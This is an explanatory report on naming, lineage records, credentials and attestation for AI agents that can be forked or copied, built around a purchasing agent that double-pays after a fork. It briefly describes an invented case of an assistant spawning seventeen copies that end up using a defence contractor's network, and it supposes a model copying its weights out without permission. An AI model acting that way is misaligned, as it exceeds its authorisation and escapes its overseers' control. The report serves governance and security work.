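# Identifiers, promise ledgers and rights registries for AI agents that can copy themselves

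## What happens to identity, promises and rights when an AI agent is copied

An AI agent is a computer system in which a large language model works on a task over many steps. It reads instructions, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment service, and uses the results to choose the next step. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Some large firms already run hundreds of agents. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Tata Steel, which has more than 300 specialised agents, and Cognizant, which has more than 200 for 350,000 employees.

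An agent consists of data, so anyone who can read the data can copy the agent. The copy may include its memory, secret keys, unfinished promises and permissions. Most records of actions, obligations and permissions rely on there being one continuing actor behind each name, which stops being true once two copies run under the same name. Researchers have proposed three kinds of record for this situation: identifiers that record an agent's descent, ledgers of promises that people can add to but not delete from, and registries of rights.

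### The parts of an agent

At the centre sits the model, the trained weights: a very large file of numbers that determines how the system turns text into more text. Many agents can run on one model at the same time. To the model, an agent adds:

- instructions, which describe its role and its limits
- memory, which holds the conversation so far, notes, files and unfinished work, promises included
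- tools, through which it acts on other systems
- keys, the secret data with which it logs in to services or signs messages
- permissions, such as a budget, a licence or access to a database

One running copy of an agent is an instance.

Permissions need more care than the rest, because they can exist in two places. A spending limit may be a line in the agent's own files or a setting at the bank. Copying the agent duplicates the line in its files but leaves the bank's setting unchanged. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes a related distinction between an agent's body (its code, prompts and configuration), the individual that runs with that body, and the authority that individual currently holds. Zhu and Wang point out that an operator can install the same body twice, or restore it after someone has revoked its authority.

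### Ways of copying

A fork occurs when one agent state gives rise to two or more instances that then develop separately. The common copying methods differ widely in what they duplicate, and some copy only part of the state.

| Method | Model | Instructions | Memory | Keys | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary subagent | Same or another | Its own | A task description | Those within reach of its tools | The parent's, often narrowed |
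| Forked subagent | Same | Same | The parent's whole conversation | Those within reach of its tools | Shared with the parent |
| Same agent loaded twice | Same | Same | None, unless both read one store | Any in the configuration | Any in the configuration |
| Machine restored from a snapshot | Same | Same | All of it | Any in memory or on disk | Any recorded inside the machine |
| Weights copied elsewhere | Same | None | None | None | None |

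Subagents are helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an ordinary subagent receives its own instructions, a task description from the parent agent and the project's standing rules. It does not receive the parent's conversation or tool results, according to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*. *Create custom subagents* says the built-in subagents inherit the parent's permissions, with extra restrictions on tools.

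A forked subagent comes much closer to a duplicate. Anthropic gives it the parent's instructions, tools, model and entire message history, and in current versions Claude can start forks by default without the user asking. Up to twenty subagents may run at once in a session under the default settings, and subagents may start further subagents down to three layers, though a fork cannot fork again. If the user grants one background subagent an approval that lasts for the session, it applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. The instances therefore share one set of permissions instead of each having its own. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes forks of the same general design in Qwen Code, a rival coding agent.

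Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* page describes a product in which a main agent directs up to 300 subagents on one task. Each subagent keeps its own notes and reports only its key conclusions, so the main agent finishes without a full account of what every subagent did.

In a simpler case, an operator loads an agent twice from the same configuration, and the two instances share no experience but may well share a login. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, lets customers start many small virtual machines (software imitations of a whole computer) from one prepared image. AWS's *Working with snapshots* warns that if a program creates an identifier or a secret during the preparation, every machine started from that image has the same one. The machines also share any starting values for random-number generators created during the preparation, so two machines can later generate the same "random" identifier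 even though neither copied it from the other.

Restoring an agent requires a checkpoint, a saved state from which an instance can start again. Wu and colleagues examined 12 systems and sorted them by what their checkpoints restore. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves messages, intermediate results and pending steps. Cline, a coding agent, saves project files and lets the user restore either the files or the task history alone. E2B, a company that rents out isolated machines ("sandboxes") for agents, saves the complete disk and memory, including running processes. None of these can undo what the agent did in the outside world after the checkpoint, such as sending an email.

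A checkpoint, usually thought of as a way to replace a failed run, can also start a second run beside the first. E2B's *Sandbox forking* describes a commercial feature that lets a developer, with one call, create up to 100 new sandboxes from a running one, each with the same files, processes and loaded data, while the original keeps running. Every new sandbox gets its own ID, but the software inside starts with whatever name and keys the original held. A developer can also keep a snapshot and start more copies from it later, which E2B suggests for rollback, trying several approaches in parallel and passing a prepared environment to other users or agents. Sail Research's *Forking* documents a similar product.

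Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot is a fast technique that predates current AI agents. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) reports restore times as low as 4 milliseconds. It also reports a side effect that matters more here, which is that a snapshot writes the contents of memory to storage, and those contents can include cryptographic secrets.

Copying the weights alone transfers the least. Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K2.6, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6*, so other people can run the model on their own machines. They get the model's abilities but nothing that belongs to a particular agent. Two firms whose agents run on Kimi share a model but not debts or budgets. A model that copied its own weights to an outside server without permission would likewise transfer only its abilities, unless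 it also copied keys and memory.

### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Four tools from cryptography do most of the work wherever computers need to establish who sent what.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a mathematical function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, there is no practical way to find two different files with the same hash. Someone who has the hash of a contract can therefore check that a copy of the contract matches.

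A key pair is two linked numbers, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner shares with everyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches both the key and the message. The check fails if someone alters the message after it is signed.

The public key is only a number, though, so a stranger cannot tell whose it is. To identify the owner, a party that others already trust signs a certificate, which is a statement, usually with an expiry date, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Web browsers use certificates to check that a site claiming to be a bank holds a key certified for the bank's address.

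All of this protects against a forger who lacks the private key, but if the key was in a copied agent's memory, both copies hold it. Both can then produce valid signatures, and the same certificate applies to both. A valid signature proves only that some holder of the key signed. Before the fork, that was enough to identify the agent because there was only one holder. Hashes do not identify the original either, because the two states have the same hash at the moment of the fork, and once they diverge, the hashes differ without showing which state is the original.

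### The purchasing agent

Suppose a small company gives its purchasing agent a budget of $900, which the agent records in its memory. The agent orders parts and promises the supplier $600 on delivery, in a message signed with its private key. The parts arrive, but before the agent pays, an operator forks it to get through the month's orders faster.

Both copies now have the same two entries in memory: $900 left to spend and $600 owed to the supplier. The first copy checks that the budget covers the debt, pays it, and records $300 left and no debt. The second copy does the same. The company's bank account holds enough for both payments, so both go through. Together the copies have spent $1,200 against a $900 budget and overpaid the supplier by $600. An auditor who read only one copy's books would find no mistake, because each set balances on its own.

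The example assumes that the budget is a figure in the agent's memory rather than a limit the bank enforces, and that nothing in the second payment marks it as a repeat of the first. If either assumption were false, the second payment might fail. But an agent holds many promises and permissions that no bank checks, and the company now faces three questions about them.

#### Which copy acted?

The bank has two payment orders, both validly signed with the same key. To find out what went wrong, or to stop the right process, the company has to know which instance sent each order, but the signatures do not contain that information.

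*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an invented case in which a person at home lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents from other makers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent that identified itself as a particular build of the assistant had approved one of the routes, but nobody can trace that build, and the operators shut down some of the other agents long ago. The article's answer to whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen depends on which systems share stable goals, and it is a theory about law as much as about software. Even the factual part of the question can lack an answer today because, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes, an agent can create others without registering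 them and without any record of the legal authority behind each.

#### Which copy owes?

Just after the fork, the $600 debt is unpaid and two instances have it in memory. If both owe it, the supplier can collect $1,200 for $600 worth of parts. If only the original owes it, someone has to establish which instance is the original, and the debtor disappears when the operator shuts that instance down. If each instance leaves the payment to the other, the supplier gets nothing.

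Questioning two copies of an agent will not show which one continues the original because, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out, they can have identical memories and give the same answers about who they are. On the paper's account, the continuation is the copy that both descends from the original and is authorised to continue.

Different rules can treat the same copy of an agent differently. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (2026) works through three sets of rules for a market in which agents perform tasks. Under the first, the copy is a new supplier, which takes on tasks, has the duty to perform them and receives the payment. Under the second, the copy is not a participant. The original owner licenses out the copied skill, and a temporary process without an account does the work and then ends. Under the third, the copy is a successor of the original, and a task that binds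 the whole lineage (the family tree of an agent and its copies) creates a single duty that they all share. A small simulation with sixteen providers, sixteen exact copies of their planning software and sixty-four prepaid tasks ran under all three. This is evidence that each set of rules is coherent, but it doesn't indicate which one a supplier should want. The simulation also copied only a planning skill without memory. The purchasing agent is a harder case because its copies already owe a debt when they are created.

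#### Which copy may spend?

The company meant to spend no more than $900. After the fork, the limit applies to each copy separately, so two copies could spend $1,800 between them. E2B allows 100 forks in one call, and together with the original they could spend $90,900.

Zhu and Wang give almost the same example. An agent that is allowed to spend 100 units produces two successors. Under a rule that checks each successor separately, both are acceptable and inherit the parent's grant, so together they can spend 200. The second part of their example concerns permissions that can't be added up like money. One successor keeps the right to read sensitive data, and the other keeps the right to send messages to outside addresses. If the two work together, data can leave the organisation in a way that no one authorised, even though neither successor has broken its own rules.

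Answering one of the three questions does not answer the others. Even if a perfect log proves that the second copy sent the second payment, the company still has to decide whether that copy owed anything and whether it had any right to spend.

### Why people, companies and ordinary programs rarely face these questions

A human being has one body, so there are never two equally genuine buyers with the same memories and signature, even though a buyer can forget having paid a supplier and pay again, or a thief can misuse the buyer's card. Arbel and colleagues see this as the main difference between humans and AI systems, whose goals are not attached to a single physical object.

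A company can act in many places at once, but it owns property and makes contracts in its own name. The debt and the bank account belong to the company whichever clerk sends the money. Two clerks sometimes pay the same invoice, but this does not create a second debt. The clerks are also separate people whom a court can tell apart, so it can ask whether each had the authority to act.

Ordinary programs are the closest comparison, because operators copy them all the time. A web shop may run on dozens of identical servers. Typically the servers keep balances and orders in one shared database, and a programmer has decided in advance which operations must not happen twice. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. Vercel's *Snapshot and Restore* organises its warnings about restored machines around this property. Marking an invoice as paid is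 idempotent, but sending $600 is not, because repeating it sends another $600.

This protection has gaps even for ordinary software. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* deals with conventional cloud programs, whose clones must become distinct again before they can safely generate identifiers and secrets. Agents add another difficulty because the language model's choices vary from run to run, which Wu and colleagues include in their model of restored agents. Two copies of the purchasing agent may therefore pay differently. If one sends $600 in a single transfer with the invoice number and the other sends two transfers of $300 with a friendly note, a bank that searches for exact duplicates will not detect the repeated payment.

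## Naming each copy and recording its descent

The bank in the purchasing example received two payment orders under one name, so the company could not tell which copy had sent which. An obvious remedy is to give every copy its own name and record which agent it came from. An identifier is a name that picks out one thing within a given system, so designers of identifiers for AI agents must first decide what that thing is.

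### What an identifier can name

| Level | What it names in the example | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm that trained the model | Whom to ask about training and safety tests |
| Model version | The exact weights the agent runs on | Known faults, and incidents with other agents on the same weights |
| Deployment | The company's own set-up of the agent | Who operates it, with which instructions and tools, and who keeps the logs |
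| Instance | The copy that sent the second payment | Which process to stop, and what that copy did |
| Branch | That copy and everything later copied from it | What the copy inherited from before the fork, and which other copies may share a fault |

How specifically a company needs to identify an agent depends on the fault. If the model tends to pay invoices twice, every agent running on the same weights may do so, and the company should report the model version. If a fraudster hid an instruction in an email that only one of two copies read, the company would need to identify that copy, because stopping both would hold up the month's orders unnecessarily. If the affected copy had since started copies of its own, the company would need to identify the whole branch, because the descendants would have the same email in memory.

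### The 2024 proposal

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching an ID to each instance. They observed that existing names do not identify individual instances. A user account separates one user's activity from another's, and an API token (a string a program uses to log in to a service) usually identifies a user or device to that one service only.

The ID that Chan and colleagues propose has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string. In the simplest version, it consists of a system identifier that all instances share, followed by an instance identifier. The attributes are any information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest three: the system card (the developer's document about the system and its tests), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of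 the instance's ancestors and descendants. They thought other attributes, such as the user's identity, were appropriate only where the stakes are high.

A 2024 proposal, written when the typical instance was a chat session, defined an instance by its user and its history of interaction. If a user regenerates an answer and continues both conversations, each branch gets its own ID and a link to their shared ancestor. If a user reloads a saved session, the tentative rule is to keep the old ID, since earlier incidents may explain later behaviour. This is sensible if the user loads the session only once, but a user who loads the same saved state twice has two running agents with the same ID.

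Users can also break the links on purpose by pasting an old conversation into a new chat. To catch this, the deployer (the organisation that runs the system for users) would have to compare users' inputs for similarities, which Chan and colleagues consider too invasive for ordinary use.

An agent's user has little reason to show an ID, so the demand has to come from governments that want to investigate fraud, service providers that want to block agents that misbehave, and people and firms that want to know which agents they can trust. All of them have some leverage. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before a large transfer, and a web service could slow down requests that come without one. The precedent is HTTPS, the secured form of web connection, which became normal without central enforcement, partly because browsers warned users about sites that lacked it. Even so, the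 paper's recommendation was only for limited experiments in which agents without IDs keep their access to services.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a fraudster starts an agent that creates subagents at several AI providers, and each subagent makes scam calls through a telephone company. The company stores the subagent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, the police follow the ancestor links from the subagents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also trace internet addresses, so on a conservative reading the IDs only save time. They also acknowledge that a fraudster who runs the agents on his own machines needn't supply IDs unless the telephone company requires them.

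An ID also has to be hard to fake. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, or invent one and claim that a trusted author issued it. Encryption and digital signatures deal with both attacks. The remaining attack is "instance spoofing", in which someone attaches a genuine ID to their own instance. The same thing happens without an attacker when an agent forks and the copy keeps the original's ID.

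### Dividing the work

By 2026 the idea had entered guidance on risk management. Researchers, company staff and officials who met in Singapore that May set out a principle of traceable identity, under which others should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Each agent has a unique identifier that others can verify, together with credentials that are limited in scope and time and that the agent cannot pass on. The principle assigns duties along the supply chain:

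- Model developers supply verifiable information about where a model comes from and what it can do. They also announce material changes, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data), so that others can repeat their checks.
- Agent developers build the system that issues credentials, and a way for an agent to prove who authorised it and for what.
- Deployers adapt the identity rules to their own use and manage each credential from issue to expiry, including fresh checks when the agent or its model changes.

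The deployer, which starts the copies, would be mainly responsible for naming them, using tools that the agent developer built. Lasting credentials are impractical for short-lived helpers that software creates, clones and deletes in quick succession, so these helpers need credentials that last only slightly longer than they do.

### Why a hash of the model is only a partial identifier

Anyone with an agent's weights file can recompute its hash, but the hash does not distinguish between agents that have the same weights. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which an identifier for a domain, such as a trading platform, must have a value for every agent in the domain and a different value for each. An attribute is a partial identifier if at least one of its values belongs to more than one agent. The paper gives the example of two trading agents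 that an operator installed from the same release. Both have the same weights hash, so the hash is a partial identifier that groups agents by release.

The hash would group the purchasing agent's two copies with every other agent on the same model, including those belonging to strangers. A hash of the agent's whole state would be no better as a lasting name, because it would change with every message the agent received.

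Ramil and colleagues therefore combine four kinds of evidence: the hash and other facts about the model, records of its behaviour, a cryptographic name, and a signed link to a human owner. The behavioural records can show that someone has swapped the model. If the documentation promises answers within 200 milliseconds and the past month's records show 220, the model may have been swapped, though overloaded hardware would also slow the answers. Behavioural records don't help distinguish two copies an hour after a fork, because they share all but the last hour of their records.

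For the cryptographic name, Ramil and colleagues use a decentralised identifier (DID), a World Wide Web Consortium standard. A DID is a string that its owner creates from a public key. Looking it up leads to a document with the owner's public keys and contact points. To check an agent's claim to a DID, a verifier chooses a message and the agent signs it with its private key. No central office issues DIDs, and Ramil and colleagues argue that this suits agents, which are forked and retired at machine speed on platforms that share no registrar.

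The argument does not fully account for forks. A DID is unique to a key, so two copies that share a key also share a DID, and that DID is no longer an identifier under the paper's own definition. The paper points out that cloning a model does not give anyone another agent's private key, but a fork can copy the key along with the model. The scheme can therefore name copies only if each one receives a new key at the fork and loses the old one.

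### A name computed from the parent's name

With fresh keys in place, the name itself can record descent. A starting point is the formula in *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), which computes an agent's name from its public key, its provider's web domain and the time:

```
name = SHA-256( public key ‖ provider's domain ‖ time )
```

SHA-256 is a widely used hash function, and the double bar means that the items are joined end to end. Other agents fetch the published record, recompute the hash and compare. For a copy, the parent's name and a fork number can replace the domain and the time:

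```
child's name = SHA-256( parent's name ‖ child's public key ‖ fork number )
```

Suppose the company uses the domain formula for its purchasing agent and the child formula for the two copies. It also keeps a birth record for each copy, containing the three items in the formula and the company's signature. With invented names, shortened to four characters, the tree looks like this:

```
7c1e   purchasing agent (root, no parent)
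├── a94f   first copy, fork number 1:  paid the supplier $600
└── 03d8   second copy, fork number 2: paid the supplier $600
```

The bank can now trace the second payment:

1. The order carries the name 03d8 and a signature. The bank fetches the birth record for 03d8 and checks the signature against the public key listed there. Whoever sent the order holds that key.
2. The bank recomputes the hash from the three items in the record and gets 03d8. If anyone had changed the parent, the key or the number, the result would be a different name.
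3. The company's signature on the record is valid, so the company approved this copy.
4. The record gives 7c1e as the parent. The bank fetches that record and recomputes the name from the key, the domain and the time. There is no further parent, and the domain belongs to the company.

The signature in step 3 is essential because the parent's name is public. Without the signature, a stranger could generate a key, choose a number and compute a name that passes step 2. The company, not the parent agent, should sign, because both copies may still hold the parent's old key and could use it to approve children of their own.

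The fork number adds little to naming, since different keys already give different names, but it helps an auditor spot unrecorded copies. If the company numbers its forks without gaps and the records show numbers 1 and 3 but not 2, one copy was left out.

The names can be used to trace a copy's ancestors but not its descendants. Nothing in the name 7c1e shows how many children that copy has, so a company that wants to stop every copy also needs a list of descendants. This is why Chan and colleagues wanted links in both directions.

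Two other designs compute keys instead of names. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, derives each agent's keys from the owner's secret phrase and passphrase plus an index number. The same inputs always give the same identity, so an owner can restore a lost agent under its old name, but two copies started with the same index will also share one identity. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) suggests, as a future extension, deriving a child's secret key from its parent's secret key and a label, so that a blockchain could hold proof of the relationship. However, the parent can repeat the calculation and sign as its child, so an investigator couldn't tell from the signature which of them had signed. The formula with a fresh public key avoids this, provided the child's private key never passes through the parent.

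*Architecture for Human-Anchored Agent Identity, Delegation, and Provenance* (Beyer, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, requires every replica to trace back to a responsible human through a chain of explicit grants. It puts less emphasis on which agent came from which, though it includes a tree in which instance A gives rise to A1 and A2. It defines no message format or protocol, so two systems could both follow it and still be unable to read each other's records.

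### Upgrades, merges and deletions

#### When the model changes

If the company moves the second copy to a newer model, the system half of its ID changes under Chan and colleagues' naming scheme, because a chatbot on a different model counts as a different system. A fine-tuned version likewise gets a new system identifier with a link to the old one. The prototype in *Code Is the Body* (2026) instead ties an agent's lasting identity to its files and history, so the operator can replace the model without renaming the agent. Only a descendant gets a new identity, with a permanent record of its direct parent and the exact saved version it came from.

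The second approach is better for debts and audits, since a model update should not make a company lose track of an agent that owes money. But a counterparty that approved the old model has a fair interest in knowing about the new one. The formula above allows for both because the name does not depend on the model. The company can keep the name 03d8 and add an entry to the agent's record with the new model and the date the agent started using it.

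#### When two agents become one

Merging is harder to record because a merged agent has two parents, and a tree allows each agent only one. Chan and colleagues would give the merged agent a new ID with links to each of its constituents, which may keep running alongside it. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) also permits several parents. The merged agent starts with a new identity, new keys and a separate memory area, and by default receives none of its parents' login details, signing keys or permissions.

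Zhu and Wang rule out merging. In their system, every agent generation except a root has exactly one authorisation parent, and a fork produces siblings under the same parent. If a developer builds an agent from someone else's code or from an old checkpoint, a separate field records this source, but the source confers no authority. The restriction seems worth accepting. A merged purchasing agent could list both copies as sources of its memory and still have a single line of authority, so nobody would have to work out whether two $900 budgets had become one of $1,800, although the agent's debts would still need a separate rule.

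#### When the company deletes an agent

When a company deletes an agent, it should keep the agent's record and just mark it as ended. If the company erased the record of 7c1e, the trace from 03d8 would stop at step 4, at a name that no one could look up. Chan and colleagues leave open how long such records should last, but mention that banks have to keep theirs for set periods. In Zhu and Wang's design, cut branches go on a list from which nothing can be removed, and each generation's identity includes markers for all its ancestors. A checker can compare those markers with the list to spot a descendant of a cut branch, even if it has a new name. A new root also never receives the same identity as an old one, even when their contents are the same, so reinstalling a deleted agent does not restore its old name.

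### Who keeps the register

Someone has to store these records and answer questions about them. In large firms, machine identities (agents, service accounts and login tokens) already outnumber human ones by more than 80 to 1, according to Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions*, compared five designs:

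| Design | Who may register | What the system checks | How a withdrawal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry (central) | Anyone with an account at GitHub, a code-hosting site | The GitHub login and, for names based on a web domain, control of that domain | Programs notice when they next poll the registry |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID (enterprise) | Agents built with Microsoft's tools appear automatically | The firm's own access policies | The firm's administrators manage it like a staff account |
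| A2A Agent Cards (self-hosted) | Anyone who can put a file on a web domain | The domain's certificate | Others notice when they next fetch the file |
| AGNTCY directory (distributed) | Any publisher whose record the network's nodes accept | The publisher's signature and the record's hash | A changed record gets a new hash, but other nodes may still hold the old one |
| NANDA Index (distributed) | Firms, governments and individuals, directly or through their own registries | Signatures on the entry and on each claim about the agent | A public status list, which takes effect in under a second |

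The MCP Registry lists tools that agents can connect to, not agents, but its method would work for both. It stores only descriptions and leaves the security of the code to the sites that host it. The figure of under a second for NANDA needs some caution because Singh and colleagues are deploying NANDA themselves and plan to connect it to AGNTCY's directory. They described Microsoft's product before detailed documentation was available.

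In the comparison, ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, is an optional addition to AGNTCY. AGNTCY's directory normally relies on Sigstore, a software-signing service that critics consider partly centralised. To reduce that dependence, a publisher could also write a hash of the record's signature to the blockchain. On a public blockchain, anyone who pays the fee can add an entry, unless the program that manages the entries restricts who can. The hash shows that the signature existed and has not changed since, but it is not evidence that the record's claims are true. Nobody can erase a blockchain entry, so a publisher can withdraw one only by adding another that cancels it.

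For the purchasing agent, the weakness of all five designs is that they list services and releases but not each running copy. An Agent Card is tied to a web address, so two copies behind one address share one card. AGNTCY is even less suitable because it names each record by the hash of its contents, so identical records merge into one. This saves storage but removes the distinction between copies that is needed after a fork. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe a model called ARIA that comes closer. It stores every delegation from one agent to another as a separate, verifiable link in a graph, so an auditor could see which agent passed work to which. A Chinese standards project also plans identifiers for both instances and agent packages. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared abilities and compliance certificates.

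Whether a register can cover every copy depends on who controls the machines. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems governed by one organisation, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no governing authority. A company that governs alone can refuse to start a copy until the register has issued it a name. Organisations that share a system can write the same rule into a contract, but must rely on each other to follow it. In an open environment no one can impose the rule, so a register contains only the agents whose operators chose to enter them.

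### Tracking an agent from place to place

If an agent uses the same name everywhere, others can track it wherever it goes. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, which advertisers use to track people across websites. An agent that runs for months reveals a lot about its user's preferences. Businesses could target it with offers, and governments could force the deployer to say whose agent it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and their users, and leaves open whether knowing an agent's ID should entitle anyone to contact it.

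Lineage records make this worse. If the purchasing agent's two copies negotiate with rival suppliers, both suppliers can see from the birth records that they are dealing with the same buyer. They can also learn from the fork numbers how many copies the buyer has started.

A common reply is to use a different name in each context. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* proposes making these names with a standard function that combines one secret with a different label for each purpose to produce separate keys. Outsiders cannot tell that the keys belong together, and losing one does not endanger the rest. Beyer goes further and makes avoiding global identifiers a goal of the whole architecture. A service should be able to establish that a responsible human stands behind an agent without learning a name it could match with another service's records. The draft also warns that implementers can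 undo this by reusing identifiers or by showing too much of the chain of grants.

Ramil and colleagues let an agent reveal only selected attributes in each setting, but every such profile includes the agent's DID, and their worked example uses the same DID on a finance platform and in a supply chain. Two platforms that compared records would immediately see that they were dealing with the same agent. A separate DID for each domain would solve the problem, and their definitions allow this because they require an identifier to be unique only within its own domain.

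However, separate names hinder the investigations for which people wanted identifiers. In another scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several web services. Each service reports the same ID to the deployer, which sees the pattern and stops the agent. If the agent used a different name with each service, the reports would seem to concern different agents, and only someone with a table linking the names could tell otherwise. The deployer is the natural keeper of that table and could open it to investigators under a court order, but Chan and colleagues fear that thieves or governments will get hold of this kind of database. The arrangement fails when the deployer is the suspect, because the services then have no way to combine their evidence.

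## Tying a credential to one running copy

A birth record helps the bank only if just one copy can sign under the recorded name. If the agent keeps its private key in its memory or files, a fork duplicates the key. With Ed25519, a common signature scheme, both copies produce identical signatures on the same payment order.

Designs for agent identity tend to leave this case out. Ramil and colleagues claim that any action signed with an agent's private key creates an "incorruptible proof". That holds against a forger who lacks the key, but not against a copy that has it. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), an architecture for agents that deal with other organisations, an agent's identifier is the hash of its public key, so two copies with the same key have the same identifier. The design omits key rotation (replacing old keys with new ones) because none of the attacks it considers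 requires it. But a fork can also happen without an attack, as in the example, where the operator only wanted to get through the month's orders.

A credential is signed data that proves an identity or a permission to someone who checks it. Engineers can tie a credential to a single running copy in several ways, most of which are older than AI agents.

### A fresh key at every start

The simplest remedy is to give each instance a new key pair when it starts and have the company certify the public key under the instance's own name. *AgentKernel* (2026), an operating system design for agents, takes a similar approach. When an operator sets up an agent, the kernel (the privileged core of the system) generates a new key pair and builds an identity card that links the key pair to the developer, the code, the operator and the deployment. A registry signs the card. The kernel keeps the private key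 and signs on the agent's behalf, so the agent's code never has the key and can't leak it.

This assumes that the system can detect the start of every copy. It can when an agent is loaded from its configuration, but an E2B fork doesn't rerun the start-up code, because the new sandbox continues from the middle of whatever the original was doing. If the kernel is inside the machine that the operator forks, the fork also copies the kernel's keys. The component that issues keys therefore has to be outside the copied state and be notified of each fork. It should also generate the keys itself, because copies whose random-number generators share their starting values may generate the same key.

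Frequent new keys make old signatures harder to check. If a supplier disputes an order from March and the agent has had forty keys since, someone has to establish which key was valid in March. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, compare two ways of publishing an account's keys, one that keeps a history of key changes and one that relies on a web domain and keeps no history. They point out that with either method, a checker needs trusted evidence of which key applied at the time, and the currently published document is not enough. The company should therefore record the dates each copy's key was valid in that copy's birth record.

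### Certificates that soon expire

A certificate that lasts an hour limits how long a stolen or copied key is useful. SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it, issues short-lived identity documents and replaces them automatically. A white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, suggests SPIFFE and SPIRE as a model for agents (South, 2025, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*).

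Expiry limits how long a certificate can be used, but not how many copies can use it. Suppose the operator forks the purchasing agent at 10:00 and its certificate runs until 10:30. Both copies can pay suppliers for half an hour, and at 10:30 both request a new certificate. An issuer that renews for anyone who can sign with the old key will renew for both, and both can keep renewing indefinitely. A stricter issuer renews each certificate only once, so the second request fails and alerts the company that two instances hold the same key. The issuer still can't tell which instance is the original, so it gives the new certificate to whichever one asks first.

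Half an hour is also a long time for software. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and argues that time-based expiry suits such agents poorly. The alternative is to cap the number of operations. A credential that is good for five payments limits the damage even if the company is slow to withdraw it. But the party that accepts the payments has to keep the count, because if the agent kept it in its own memory, two copies could make ten payments between them.

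SPIRE identifies a program using information about the infrastructure the program runs on. A supplier that cannot see the company's servers lacks this information, so SPIRE's reach is narrower than a supplier would need. South regards this limitation as a significant obstacle for agents that work across organisations.

### Keys that stay in hardware

A security chip can generate a key and sign messages with it without releasing the key. Passkeys, the replacement for passwords on phones and laptops, often rely on such chips. Agents today mostly use secrets that anyone can copy and that give broad access. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes giving them hardware keys instead, along with a separate credential for each service, permissions that a human signs for a limited purpose, and human approval of individual actions, on another device if necessary. The design is one author's proposal and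 would run on top of existing login protocols.

Copying an agent's memory to another computer does not copy the key. But if the operator starts a second copy on the same computer and both copies have access to the chip, the chip signs for both with the same key. The bank can then tell which machine sent the order but not which copy. To separate the copies, the software between the agents and the chip has to give each copy its own key and stop it from using the other's. In a rented virtual machine, the "chip" may be a program, and a snapshot of the machine can then include its contents.

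### Why two clones can both pass attestation

Attestation is a signed statement, usually from hardware, about which software is running and where. A bank could use it to accept only the approved version of the purchasing agent. This protects against tampering, but the bank would still accept two copies of that version.

Researchers have studied the problem on Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of some Intel processors that runs a program in an enclave, a part of memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The processor gives each enclave two identities, one computed from the program's code and the other naming its developer. Attestation certifies both, but two enclaves running the same program on the same machine have the same two identities. According to *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026), Intel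 acknowledges that it has no way to tell them apart.

SGX does prevent some copying. Nobody can copy the memory of a running enclave into another one, and nobody can open an enclave's saved data on a different machine. What remains possible is a second start on the same machine:

1. An enclave passes attestation, and a service sends it a secret, such as a signing key.
2. The enclave encrypts the secret and saves it to disk. The encryption key depends only on the machine and the enclave's identity.
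3. Whoever controls the operating system starts a second enclave with the same program. It has the same identity, so it can decrypt the file.
4. Both enclaves now hold the signing key.

Briongos and colleagues analysed 72 applications designed for SGX and found 14 open to attacks of this kind. Databases did worst, with nine of the 14 databases vulnerable. By cloning a database, an attacker can show two users different contents under the same name. The researchers worked mainly from design documents and counted an application as vulnerable only if the attacker gained something meaningful. They had no category for AI agents, so we can't infer much from these results about how many agent systems have the weakness. But the reasoning applies to any attestation that reports only which code is running.

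Three of the 14 vulnerable applications already used a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. The enclave stores the current count with its data and later rejects data with an older count. This guards against someone restoring an old state, but not against a clone. Suppose the purchasing agent's budget of $900 is saved with count 17. Two enclaves start together, both read 17, and both accept the $900 as current. Each can pay $600 before either saves its new balance. *No Forking Way* (2023), an earlier paper on the same attacks, explains that this works only if the clones run at the same time, between two updates of the saved state.

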